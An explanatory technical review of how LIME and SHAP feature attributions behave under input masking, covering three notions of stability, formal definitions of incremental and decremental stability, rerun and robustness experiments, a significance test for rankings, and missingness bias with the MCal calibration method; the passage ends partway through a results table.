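# Stability of LIME and SHAP explanations under input masking, and what can be guaranteed

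## How LIME and SHAP use masking, and three meanings of stability

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) are widely used methods for explaining individual predictions of machine-learning models. Both are feature attribution methods, which score each part of an input by how much it mattered to the model's output. Neither needs access to the model's inner workings. They hide some parts of the input, run the model again and record how the output changes, then compute the scores from many such repetitions. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and showed that the two methods share a common form.

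Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate LIME's purpose with a model that predicts flu. LIME marks the patient's sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can compare that list with what she knows. When she does, she assumes that LIME would produce the same list if she ran it again, that it would produce a similar list for a nearly identical patient, and that the model's prediction actually depends on the listed symptoms. Researchers have used the word "stability" for all three properties, but each needs its own guarantee.

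### Classifiers, features, masks and filler values

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns a probability for each possible class. The probabilities add up to 1, and the predicted class is the one with the highest probability. A feature is any unit of the input that an analyst decides to hide or show as a whole, such as a column in a loan application, a word in a sentence or a patch of an image. The number of features, n, depends heavily on this choice. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, but Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, group them into 64 patches, so n is 64.

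A mask α is a list of n zeros and ones, where a one marks a visible feature and a zero a hidden one. The notation x⊙α means the input x with the features marked zero hidden. For a four-word sentence, the mask (1, 0, 0, 1) keeps the first and last words.

Most classifiers cannot accept an input with missing features, so a hidden feature has to be replaced with a filler value. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) distinguish three common choices in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*. If the hidden feature is a loan applicant's age, the analyst can insert one fixed number, the ages of randomly chosen other customers, or the ages of customers who resemble the applicant in the columns that remain visible. Random ages are easy to obtain but can produce unrealistic combinations, such as a pensioner aged 23. Matching ages avoid this but are harder to estimate accurately.

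### LIME: a linear model fitted to masked copies

LIME approximates the classifier around one input with a model simple enough to read. For images, the default procedure, as Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What does LIME really see in images?*, set it out, runs like this:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are small patches of similar colour. There are typically about 100.
2. Toss a fair coin for each superpixel to decide whether it stays visible, and replace every hidden one with its own average colour. Make 1,000 altered copies in this way.
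3. Run the classifier on each copy and note the probability of the class to be explained.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks as more of the image disappears.
5. Fit a linear model b₀ + b₁α₁ + … + bₙαₙ that predicts the classifier's output from the mask, with the smallest possible weighted sum of squared errors (plus a small penalty on large coefficients).
6. Read off the coefficients b₁ to bₙ as attribution scores, and highlight the superpixels with the largest positive ones, usually five.

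The weight in step 4 is exp(−D²/(2 × 0.25²)), where D is 1 minus the square root of the visible share of superpixels. A copy with a quarter of its superpixels hidden gets a weight of 0.87, one with half hidden gets 0.50, and one with nine tenths hidden gets 0.02. Copies close to the original get the most weight, but the coin tosses produce hardly any of them. With 100 superpixels, about 96% of masks hide between 40 and 60. LIME's model is therefore fitted mostly to half-hidden images, and almost never to the original with a patch or two missing or to an image reduced to its few most important patches.

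Garreau and Mardaoui derived the values that the coefficients approach as the number of copies grows. In the simplest case, where all copies have equal weight, a superpixel's coefficient approaches the classifier's average output with that superpixel visible minus its average output with it hidden. A high coefficient therefore means that showing the superpixel raises the classifier's output on average when the other superpixels are hidden at random. The five superpixels with the highest coefficients, shown alone, may not produce the same prediction as the full image.

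The name "LIME" also covers a range of settings. Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out the hidden superpixels and kept only K features, which they chose with a sparse regression before fitting the final coefficients. For tables, according to its documentation, the LIME software package draws new values for each numerical column from a normal distribution with that column's mean and spread in the training data, and draws new categories according to their distribution in the training data.

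### SHAP: the average effect of revealing a feature

SHAP takes its scores from cooperative game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players according to what each of them adds. In SHAP the players are the features and the winnings are the model's output. Write N for the set of all n features, S for a subset of them, and v(S) for the output when only the features in S are visible. The score of feature i is

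sᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The right-hand bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the visible set S. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain the factorials in the left-hand bracket as a probability. If the features are revealed one at a time in random order, the bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i. A feature's Shapley value is therefore the average change in the output when that feature is revealed, and the Shapley values of all the features add up to the difference between the prediction for the full input and the output with everything hidden.

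Sarpong and Commey use a toy model that multiplies two features, f = x₁x₂, at the input (1, 1). If the filler value is 0 for both, the output stays at 0 when the first feature is revealed and rises to 1 when the second is, whichever order they come in. Each feature comes second in half of the orders, so each gets a SHAP score of ½. If the filler for x₁ is 1 instead, hiding x₁ has no effect, x₂ causes the whole rise, and the scores become 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Both results are correct. A SHAP score is defined only relative to a filler value, so two people who choose different fillers are computing different quantities.

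The formula quickly becomes impossible to evaluate as the number of features, n, grows. For each feature there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ subsets of the others, and the model has to process 2ⁿ subsets in all. A table with 10 columns has 1,024 subsets, which is manageable. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features, or roughly a million subsets. A photograph divided into 64 patches has 1.8 × 10¹⁹ subsets.

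Kernel SHAP, the version that works with any model, gets around this by sampling. Lundberg and Lee proved that the Shapley values are also the solution to a weighted linear regression of the kind LIME uses, provided that a mask with |α| visible features gets the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, |α|) × |α| × (n − |α|) ]

where C(n, |α|) is the number of masks of that size. For the empty and the full mask the weight is infinite, which in practice means that the linear model must match the classifier exactly at those two points. Among the rest, nearly empty and nearly full masks count most. With 64 patches, the 64 masks that show a single patch carry about sixteen times the combined weight of all the masks that show 32. LIME's weights, which Lundberg and Lee describe as heuristic, decline steadily as more of the image disappears, so even with identical fillers the two methods would generally return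 different scores.

By default, according to the SHAP package's documentation, the program re-evaluates the model 2n + 2,048 times per prediction, or 2,176 times for 64 patches. The fillers for masked features come from a background dataset, usually rows of training data. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan applicant with a good payment history, low savings and a large requested loan. To hide the payment history, Kernel SHAP replaces it with the payment history from each background row in turn, runs the model on every resulting application and averages the outputs. Hwang and colleagues used 100 background rows, as is common in SHAP's official tutorials. A different set of 100 rows would have given somewhat different averages, and so different scores.

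### From scores to a selected set

People seldom use the raw scores and instead look at the features that score highest, as does much of the research on guarantees. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual conversion, which is to keep the k features with the highest scores and drop the rest. The explanation then becomes a mask, φ(x), with k ones. Xue and colleagues often keep the top quarter, which is 16 patches out of 64.

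Hwang and colleagues rank features by the absolute value of their scores, whereas LIME's image display shows only features with positive scores. A feature that counts strongly against the predicted class would therefore appear only in Hwang and colleagues' list. Converting scores to a list of top features also discards the differences between scores. If the list holds 16 patches, and the 16th scores 0.031 and the 17th scores 0.030, a tiny fluctuation in the scores can swap the two patches and change the explanation.

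### Three properties with one name

*Rerun stability* means that the same method, applied twice to the same model and input, returns the same scores or ranking. Hwang and colleagues give the example of Alice, whose loan application a credit model rejects with high confidence. One run of SHAP lists the credit amount, her existing credit lines and the loan's duration as the three main factors. A second run on the same model and application lists her savings, the status of her checking account and her credit history. The advice Alice gets on improving her chances next time therefore depends on a random draw.

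*Robustness to input changes* concerns two inputs instead of two runs. Lin and colleagues ask whether the scores for x and x′ must be close when x and x′ are close. Suppose a classifier recognises the same dog in two photographs taken a second apart, the second slightly brighter. The explanation is robust if it highlights roughly the same parts of both pictures, and fragile if it jumps from the ears to the lawn.

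*Stability under masking* keeps the input and the explanation fixed and tests whether the predicted class stays the same as more of the input is revealed. Consider a classifier that classifies the review "Not a dull moment, wonderful" as positive, and an explanation that selects only the word "wonderful". The classifier still predicts "positive" from that word alone. Revealing "dull" as well may change the prediction to negative, and revealing "not" may then change it back. The test compares predicted classes, not scores, so an explanation can fail it even if a rerun would reproduce the explanation exactly.

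Guaranteeing one of these properties does not guarantee another. An explainer that always selects the top left corner of a photograph has perfect rerun stability and perfect robustness to input changes, yet the model may predict any class from that corner alone. In a photograph of two goldfish, the patches covering either fish might be enough to secure the prediction, whichever other patches are revealed. An explainer that picks a different fish on different runs would then be stable under masking but unstable on rerun. Fixing the random seed would make it pick the same fish every time, which solves the rerun problem in a formal sense but does not affect the other two properties.

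Papers use similar terms for different properties, which makes confusion likely. Sarpong and Commey list "Lipschitz stability" as a desirable property of attribution methods, meaning that the scores change at a bounded rate when the input changes. Xue and colleagues also rely on Lipschitz continuity, but they bound how fast the classifier's probabilities change as features are switched on and off.

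### Consistency, incremental stability and decremental stability

The formal work on masking starts from a simple comparison. Xue and colleagues write f(x) ≅ f(x′) when the classifier predicts the same class for x and x′, whatever the exact probabilities. An explanation is *consistent* when the selected features alone give the same class as the full input:

f(x) ≅ f(x⊙φ(x))

Lundberg and Lee use "consistency" to mean that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. SHAP values have this property by construction, but it is unrelated to Xue and colleagues' definition of consistency, which SHAP values do not automatically meet.

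Consistency tests a single mask. A stronger requirement is for the predicted class to stay the same whichever features are added to the selected ones. The notation α ⪰ φ(x) means that the mask α shows at least all the selected features. An explanation is *stable*, without qualification, when f(x⊙α) ≅ f(x⊙φ(x)) for every α ⪰ φ(x). With k of n features selected, there are 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ such masks. Selecting 16 of 64 patches gives 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion, so Xue and colleagues work with two more limited versions.

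*Incremental stability* with radius r means that revealing any r or fewer features beyond the selected ones leaves the class unchanged:

f(x⊙α) ≅ f(x⊙φ(x)) for all α ⪰ φ(x) with ‖α − φ(x)‖₁ ≤ r

The expression ‖α − φ(x)‖₁ counts the positions where the two masks differ. With 16 patches selected, radius 1 involves 48 additional masks, one for each unselected patch, and radius 5 involves about 1.9 million. Jin and colleagues call the same property hard stability.

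*Decremental stability* with radius r approaches from the other end. It starts with the full input and hides any r or fewer of the unselected features, and the class must remain the one that the selected features give:

f(x⊙α) ≅ f(x⊙φ(x)) for all α ⪰ φ(x) with ‖1 − α‖₁ ≤ r

where 1 is the mask that shows everything. The full input is itself one of the masks covered, so decremental stability always includes consistency. Incremental stability does not. A selection can lead firmly to the wrong class, and go on doing so as a few more patches appear, without ever agreeing with the full image. If both properties hold with a radius of at least half the number of unselected features, the two ranges meet in the middle and the explanation is stable outright. In the example that would take a radius of 24.

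Xue and colleagues give an example in which a Vision Transformer, an image classifier that processes a picture as a grid of patches, labels a photograph "Goldfish". SHAP scores the patches, and the classifier still predicts "Goldfish" when only the top-scoring quarter is visible, so the explanation is consistent. Revealing one more patch of 28 by 28 pixels changes the label to "Axolotl", a kind of salamander, so the explanation is not incrementally stable even at radius 1. Jin and colleagues show a similar case for LIME, in which the selected parts of a photograph preserve the label "Loggerhead Sea Turtle", but adding three features changes it to "Coral Reef".

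The DebugML blog, where Xue and colleagues presented their work in plainer language, takes the flip as a sign that the selection lacks important features and is more plausible than convincing. That reading is open to some doubt, because new evidence should be able to change a classifier's answer without showing a fault in the explanation. This objection would be stronger if the extra patch had shown an axolotl. But the complete photograph also contains that patch, and the classifier labels the whole image a goldfish. The flip occurs only at an intermediate stage, with most of the picture hidden, and could stem from the choice of patches or from how the classifier handles partly hidden images. (Hiding parts of an image can itself push predictions in one direction, an effect known as missingness bias.) Xue and colleagues therefore treat stability as a property of the classifier and the explanation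 method together, and improving either could in principle remove the flip.

Under Xue and colleagues' definitions, an explanation that selects every feature is perfectly stable but uninformative, so a stability claim means little without the value of k. They also describe a procedure that adds features in order of their scores until the selection passes the desired tests, but it does not keep the selection small. The definitions hide features by setting them to zero, while LIME by default computes its image scores by filling hidden regions with average colours, and a selection made with one filler may fail with the other. The definitions also do not cover the removal of selected features, so a fully stable explanation could still fail when just one of its patches is removed.

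Researchers have studied these properties with several kinds of evidence, which can establish different things. Experiments that rerun an explainer or vary the masks can show that a failure occurs and how often. A single mask that flips the prediction refutes a claim of incremental stability, but testing a thousand masks without finding a flip does not prove the claim when there are millions to check. Proofs cover all the masks at once, but only for classifiers that meet the conditions of the theorem. Certification runs apply such a theorem to actual models and images and report the resulting radius, which may be less than a single feature. Statistical estimates use randomly drawn masks to bound the share that change the prediction, with a stated margin of error and chance of being wrong. Exact verification rules out every counterexample for a given model and input, but it is difficult for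 the same reason as computing exact Shapley values, which is that the number of cases can double with each additional feature.

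## Experiments that rerun the explainer or slightly change the input

Rerun stability is the easiest of the three properties to test because it takes only a second run. LIME draws new masked copies on every run, so *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) describes it as unstable by design. Kernel SHAP has two sources of randomness, the masks it samples and the background rows that supply its filler values.

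### Rerunning SHAP on the same model and input

Hwang and colleagues tested SHAP on four tabular datasets: German Credit (988 loan applicants, 16 features), Diabetes (392 patients, 8 features), ACS Income (45,960 people from a US census survey, 8 features) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers, 10 features). They trained five types of model on each dataset: a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost (which builds trees in sequence), a plain neural network and FT-Transformer, a more elaborate neural network for tables. One random seed controlled model training, and a separate seed controlled which 100 background rows were chosen. With five background seeds, each test case has five explanations, which form ten pairs to compare.

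The table gives Hwang and colleagues' results for FT-Transformer when only the explainer's seed varied.

| Dataset | Pairs of runs with different top-three sets | Pairs with a different leading feature | Cases where the five runs did not all agree on the leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| ACS Income | 24% | not reported | not reported |
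| Give Me Some Credit | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |

On the two small datasets, the top-ranked feature usually stayed the same, and most of the disagreement was lower in the ranking. On Give Me Some Credit, two runs had different top-ranked features nearly half the time.

Much of this variation comes from the background rows. For Give Me Some Credit, SHAP could evaluate every possible mask. When Hwang and colleagues raised the background from 100 rows to 1,600, the share of pairs with different top-three sets fell from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes it fell to about zero once the background included all 313 training rows. German Credit has 65,536 possible masks, far more than SHAP tried, and disagreement for the neural networks remained at roughly 9 to 13% even with the full training set as background. Hwang and colleagues could not fully control the software's random choice of masks, so they do not attribute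 all of the variation to the background. Larger backgrounds also take more computing time. Even with 100 rows, explaining the 9,000 test cases of Give Me Some Credit once took about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

Using 100 cluster centres of the training data as the background takes less computation and gives scores that barely differ between runs. But for the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those computed with the full training data in 89% of comparisons, against 6% when the background was randomly chosen rows. The cluster centres are different filler values, so they define a different SHAP score, and rerunning the explainer would not reveal the discrepancy.

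The ℓ2 distance, a popular measure of disagreement, misses most of these changes. It is the straight-line distance between two lists of scores, found by squaring the difference for each feature, adding up the squares and taking the root. Hwang and colleagues calculated how far apart two lists would typically be if a total score of 0.4 fell on the features at random, with most of it going to a third of them. The share of pairs that exceeded this threshold rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. Alice, the rejected loan applicant from the German Credit data, shows how that can happen. Across her five runs, the score for existing credit lines ranged from 0.004 to 0.084, and its rank from 11th to 2nd. The score varied by 0.08, while the threshold for this dataset works out at about 0.13. Her scores were close enough together for changes of this size to reorder them, and none of her features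 reached the top three in more than three of the five runs.

The model gave Alice a 94% probability of being a bad risk, so a confident prediction does not guarantee a stable explanation. Hwang and colleagues compared confident predictions (a probability of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1) with uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6). Explanations of uncertain predictions generally varied more, but on Give Me Some Credit several models showed the opposite pattern. Hwang and colleagues suggest this is because the scores there are small and close together. SHAP scores add up to the difference between a prediction and the background average, and only 6.7% of these borrowers fell seriously behind on payments. A confident prediction that someone will repay is therefore close to the average, so its SHAP scores have a small total. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

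Changing the training seed generally caused more disagreement than changing the explainer's seed on the two small datasets, and less on the two large ones. Disagreement caused by changing the training seed isn't necessarily an error in SHAP, because two models with similar accuracy can rely on different features.

### Telling noise from a change of procedure

A change in an explanation after a setting is altered means little unless it is larger than the change from a plain rerun. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, included such a rerun when comparing six ways to generate LIME's samples. The model was a random forest trained on six features of the Adult dataset, a US census extract often used to predict income. To produce a reference explanation for each of 250 people, Burger found the 150 most similar people in the training data, drew 1,500 records from that group and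 fitted LIME's linear model to them.

Four of the other schemes used the same 150 people. One drew new records. The other three independently shuffled the numerical columns, the categorical columns or all columns of the reference records, which breaks links such as the one between age and working hours. The last scheme was LIME's own generator, which uses statistics from the whole training set. Burger recorded how often the top feature differed from the reference, and how closely each linear model reproduced the forest's predictions for similar people outside the training data.

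| Source of the samples (Burger) | Top feature differs from the reference | Mean squared error against the forest |
|---|---|---|
| New draw from the same group | 8.0% | 0.0064 |
| Numerical columns shuffled | 16.4% | 0.0064 |
| Categorical columns shuffled | 17.6% | 0.0066 |
| All columns shuffled | 20.4% | 0.0066 |
| LIME's own generator | 90.0% | 0.0172 |

The first row measures ordinary sampling noise. Shuffling changed the top feature about twice as often as this noise did, yet the linear models fitted the forest almost equally well, so models that fit well can still rank the features differently.

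The 90% mismatch rate is too high to be noise. Choosing the top feature at random from six would produce a mismatch about 83% of the time, so LIME's own generator must differ systematically from the reference. Burger's design does not isolate the cause, because LIME's samples spread over a wider region, came from the whole population instead of a local group, and did not preserve the links between features. An anomaly detector flagged 36% of them as unusual, compared with 4% of the reference samples. The reference is not ground truth, so the 90% figure measures how often the two procedures disagree, not how often LIME is wrong.

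Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, used the noise from rerunning an explainer as an explicit threshold for judging the effect of a changed input. Patel trained a random forest on 12 features of the Adult dataset and then, without retraining it, replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band, using 3, 5 or 10 bands. With three bands of equal width, everyone under about 41 was given an age of 29.2. For 120 people, Patel compared the resulting change in the score for age with the change from a new random seed alone. The typical change in SHAP's score exceeded the noise under all six ways of forming the bands, by factors of 2.4 to 59. LIME's exceeded it under only two, both with three bands.

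On a common scale, LIME's scores varied about five times as much as SHAP's between identical runs. That noise can mask a real effect, so this result does not make LIME the more reliable method. For both methods, the old and new top three typically contained the same features, so a reader who looked only at those would usually have noticed no change.

Patel also showed that, for Kernel SHAP, rounding age inside a frozen model is equivalent to explaining the original model for a person of the rounded age, against a background of people with rounded ages. Rounding therefore changed the forest's effective input without changing its parameters. A 40-year-old's explanation became that of a 29-year-old, so some of the change in SHAP's score may be correct. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, but the predicted probabilities changed more often.

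Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, asked how far down a feature ranking a reader can trust the order. They took 50 cases from each of four datasets, explained each case 50 times, and estimated the distribution of every feature's score. To calculate the separability of two features, they divided the area where the two distributions overlap by the total area the distributions cover, then subtracted the result from 1. Separability is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. A ranking is k-stable if all pairs among its top k features have a separability of at least 0.9.

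On the Churn and Diabetes datasets, SHAP's scores were practically identical in every run. With a random forest, SHAP's k was at least as high as LIME's for every case in those two datasets, for 74% of cases in a heart disease dataset and for 96% in a mobile phone dataset. This seems to contradict Hwang and colleagues, who found different top-three sets in 30% of comparisons on diabetes data. The results probably differ because the experiments varied different things. Hwang and colleagues drew a new background of 100 rows for each run. If the background stays fixed, a table with 8 features has only 256 masks, and SHAP can evaluate them all, so sampling adds no randomness. Conti and colleagues point to their large sample size as a reason for the stability. They also warn that a method that always returned the same arbitrary, distinct scores would be perfectly k-stable.

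### A statistical test for the order of the top features

Drawing more samples can reduce sampling noise, and a statistical test can show when there are enough. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, start from the fact that a sampled SHAP score is an average of the differences v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) from the Shapley formula, each computed for one random set S. With enough samples, the average ŝᵢ approximately follows a normal distribution around the true score sᵢ.

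To confirm that the first-ranked feature really is the most important, Goldwasser and Hooker test it against every other feature j. An ordinary comparison would be too lenient, because the feature may have come first by luck. Their test therefore takes the selection into account:

p₁ⱼ = [1 − Φ((ŝ₁ − m)/w)] / [1 − Φ((c − m)/w)]

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and e₁ and eⱼ are the standard errors of the scores ŝ₁ and ŝⱼ. The weighted average of the two scores is m = (eⱼ²ŝ₁ + e₁²ŝⱼ)/(e₁² + eⱼ²), and w = e₁²/√(e₁² + eⱼ²). The cutoff c is the larger of m and the highest score among the remaining features. The value p₁ⱼ is the probability that feature 1 would score at least this high if it were no more important than feature j, given that it ranked first.

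The procedure verifies first place if p₁ⱼ is at most the chosen error rate for every j. It then tests second place against every feature ranked below it, and so on until a test fails. If it verifies K places at an error rate of 5%, the probability that all K are correct is at least 95%. A second version verifies which features belong in the top K, but not their order.

The cost depends mainly on how close the scores are. When the runner-up is the hardest feature to rule out, the number of samples needed for each of the two features is approximately

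n = z² (σ₁² + σ₂²) / (ŝ₁ − ŝ₂)²

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of single samples and z is 1.96 for an error rate of 5%. Suppose both standard deviations are 0.1. A gap of 0.01 between the scores then takes about 770 samples per feature, and a gap of 0.001 takes about 77,000. Halving the gap quadruples the cost, and if two features are equally important, no number of samples will establish an order.

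Goldwasser and Hooker checked the test on 30 inputs from each of five datasets, with 50 reruns per input. For both Kernel SHAP and a simpler sampling method, the share of runs with a wrongly verified ranking never exceeded the chosen error rate. But the test often verified very little. On German Credit, at an error rate of 5%, it could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs.

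Sampling until the test passes breaks the guarantee, because every additional test is another chance to pass by luck. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two valid alternatives. SPRT-SHAP uses a stricter sequential test that allows sampling to stop at any time. StableSHAP discards the samples for an undecided pair of features and draws a new set, using the formula above to guide its size. StableSHAP verified the order of the top five features on all five datasets, and its error rate stayed within the allowed limit. SPRT-SHAP failed to verify the order in nine of ten settings. A version adapted for LIME verified the top five on three of the five datasets.

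The theorem assumes that the scores are independent, unbiased and normally distributed, with known variances. Kernel SHAP uses the same masks for all features, so its scores are not independent. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the low error rates found for Kernel SHAP in experiments.

Verifying a ranking addresses only sampling noise. The ranking applies to the whole training dataset if each sample draws a new row from it, but only to 100 background rows if the program reuses the same 100 throughout. Another analyst with a different 100 could verify a different order. By verifying the ranking, Alice's bank could be almost certain which three of her features score highest, but it would still not know whether the model would reject her based on those three alone.

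### Explaining slightly different inputs

To test robustness to input changes, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured the largest change in the scores relative to the change in the input:

L̂(x) = max ‖s(x) − s(x′)‖₂ / ‖x − x′‖₂, over all x′ within a distance ε of x

where s(x) is the list of attribution scores for x. This is an estimate of a local Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast the scores can change near x. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set ε to 0.1 and used an optimisation routine to search for the worst x′. Because LIME and SHAP are slow, the search could run each of them only 40 times per input.

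With random forests on standard tabular datasets, some pairs of almost identical inputs had considerably different explanations. On images of handwritten digits, a little random noise barely changed the classifier's probabilities but sometimes changed the explanations dramatically. All the methods tested were sensitive on the digits, LIME most of all. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) later applied a similar measure to two simpler models, logistic regression and naive Bayes, and again found SHAP more robust than LIME.

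A low estimate does not prove that an explanation is robust, since 40 attempts may miss the worst case. Guarantees on this kind of change require a theorem, such as the bound on SHAP scores in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022). Rerun noise can also inflate the estimate. If two runs on the same input differ by 0.01, and the experiment compares inputs 0.001 apart, the ratio is about 10 even if the input change has no effect. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report no rerun baseline of the kind Patel used, so part of LIME's poor result may be sampling noise.

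They also questioned whether an explanation should be robust when the model is not. They thought an explanation used for debugging should probably include everything that influenced the output, however erratic, while one used to understand the phenomenon behind the data should focus on features that the model uses consistently.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (*Rethinking Robustness*, 2025) go further and argue that such tests attribute changes in the model's own output to the explainer. When they added random noise of up to 0.05 to the pixels of an image, the classifier mislabelled about half of the noisy copies. At 0.06 it mislabelled 85%, although the copies were still close to the original. If the model's answer changes, a faithful explanation should usually change too. This is a reasonable objection to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's overall estimates, which don't limit how much the output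 may change. It is weaker for their digit examples, where the explanations changed even though the predicted probability hardly did.

Kiourti and colleagues propose counting two inputs as similar only if the model's outputs are also similar. Their measure averages the change in attribution scores over images close to the original. It includes only images whose logit for the predicted class (the raw score before conversion to a probability) differs from the original's by at most δ. To find such images, they train a separate image generator for each input. They compared well-trained classifiers with deliberately undertrained ones; in one pair, the accuracies on small colour photographs were 83.9% and 56.9%. An older sensitivity measure ranked the attribution methods differently for the two classifiers, while the new one ranked them in the same order. The experiments covered mostly gradient-based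 methods and did not include LIME or SHAP.

A consistent order shows that the measure depends less on the quality of the classifier, but not that the order is right. The limit on output changes was also loose. The examples use δ = 5, and a shift of 5 in the predicted class's logit changes its odds by a factor of about 148 if the other logits stay the same. Even when the outputs are identical, an accurate explanation may have to change. A classifier could give two photographs of the same pair of goldfish the same score while relying on the left fish in one and the right fish in the other.

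## Experiments that change what is masked and how

Before running LIME or SHAP, an analyst has to decide what counts as one feature and what replaces a hidden feature. In the toy model f = x₁x₂, changing only the filler value moved all the credit to one feature. Trained classifiers add another difficulty because many masked inputs are unlike anything in the training data.

### How masking itself affects the scores

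An image classifier usually learns from complete photographs, but LIME and SHAP run it on photographs with dozens of patches blacked out or replaced with an average color. *MotionBench-XAI* (2026), a benchmark for models of data that change over space and time, points out that simple replacement values can also give a human skeleton anatomically impossible movements. LIME and SHAP compute their scores from the model's outputs on such inputs, which ordinary training does not prepare it to handle.

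Suppose that each black patch lowers the probability of "tumour" by 0.01, whatever it covers. This adds 0.01 to every patch's importance score and leaves the ranking unchanged. In practice, the added amount probably differs between patches. In a brain scan, a black patch over the dark border changes nothing, while one over bright healthy tissue changes the image considerably. Healthy tissue may therefore rank above more relevant areas.

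Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, called this kind of distortion missingness bias. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

missingness bias = D_KL(P_masked ‖ P_clean) = Σ_c P_masked(c) × ln[P_masked(c) / P_clean(c)]

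Here P_clean(c) is the share of complete inputs that the classifier assigns to class c, and P_masked(c) is the corresponding share for inputs in which each feature was equally likely to be hidden. The bias is 0 if masking does not change the shares. If a classifier splits complete scans evenly between "tumour" and "healthy" but labels 74% of masked scans "healthy", the bias is about 0.12.

Sridhar and colleagues show a brain scan that a Vision Transformer correctly labels "tumour". When they black out irrelevant patches, the label changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. Across many scans, masking shifted predictions towards "healthy" even when it left the central patches visible, where tumours are most likely to be. Lost evidence therefore does not fully explain the shift. An explanation that selected exactly the tumour's patches would fail the test of decremental stability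 on the first scan because of the classifier's response to black patches.

The measure compares only overall class frequencies, so opposite errors can cancel. If masking changed ten predictions from "tumour" to "healthy" and ten from "healthy" to "tumour", the bias would be 0.

### Blacked-out patches and deleted tokens

Jain and colleagues removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ImageNet photographs and compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with a small Vision Transformer. When they blacked out half of each image, ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle". ResNet classified one photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. Even with only a quarter of the image hidden, when ResNet's prediction changed, the new one had little to do with the original.

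A convolutional network needs a complete rectangle of pixels, but a Vision Transformer processes a set of tokens, each representing a patch and its position. Jain and colleagues could therefore delete the tokens of hidden patches instead of filling the patches in. The transformer then mostly kept its prediction or switched to a related class, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) similarly blocks attention to hidden tokens in models that process both images and text, on the grounds that black pixels still carry information.

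Jain and colleagues tested how the filler colour affects LIME by explaining the same predictions with eight colours and comparing the top-scoring patches for every pair of colours. For ResNet, the selections agreed hardly more than random ones would. For the transformer, masking deleted tokens instead of filling patches with a colour, so the explanations necessarily agreed perfectly, which is not evidence that they were correct.

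Missingness bias also undermined a common test of explanations, which hides the top-scoring patches and checks whether the prediction changes. On ResNet, LIME's explanations of that network did no better in this test than explanations of other models or random selections, because blacking out any set of patches changed the predictions at about the same rate. On the transformer, LIME's explanations of that model did best. Retraining ResNet with half the patches removed made LIME's explanations of it distinguishable from random selections.

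### Correcting the outputs of a finished model

Retraining is expensive, and it is impossible for a model that the analyst cannot modify. Sridhar and colleagues proposed MCal, which leaves the model alone and adjusts its logits, the raw class scores. For m classes, it replaces the list of logits z with

R(z) = Wz + b

where W is an m × m matrix and b is a list of m numbers. This is an affine transformation, which rescales, mixes and shifts the logits. A classifier with four classes needs only 20 parameters.

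To fit W and b, Sridhar and colleagues pair each complete input with masked copies. They then minimise the cross-entropy between the corrected predictions on the masked copies and the class that the original model predicted for the complete input. This is the average of −ln(p), where p is the corrected probability of that class. The objective is convex in W and b, so gradient descent cannot get trapped in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. Fitting took at most five seconds in a test of training-set sizes. Convexity guarantees only the fit to the training pairs. It does not ensure a low missingness bias on new inputs, and MCal minimises cross-entropy rather than that bias.

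Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets. They used a Vision Transformer for images, with features hidden by black patches; the language model Llama-3.1-8B for exam questions, with features replaced by the placeholder word "UNKWORDS"; and XGBoost for tabular data, with features replaced by column averages. The table gives the missingness bias from *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, averaged over masking rates from zero to at least 90%.

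| Dataset | Original model | Different filler | Retrained model | Built-in masking | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI (images) | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.0267 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
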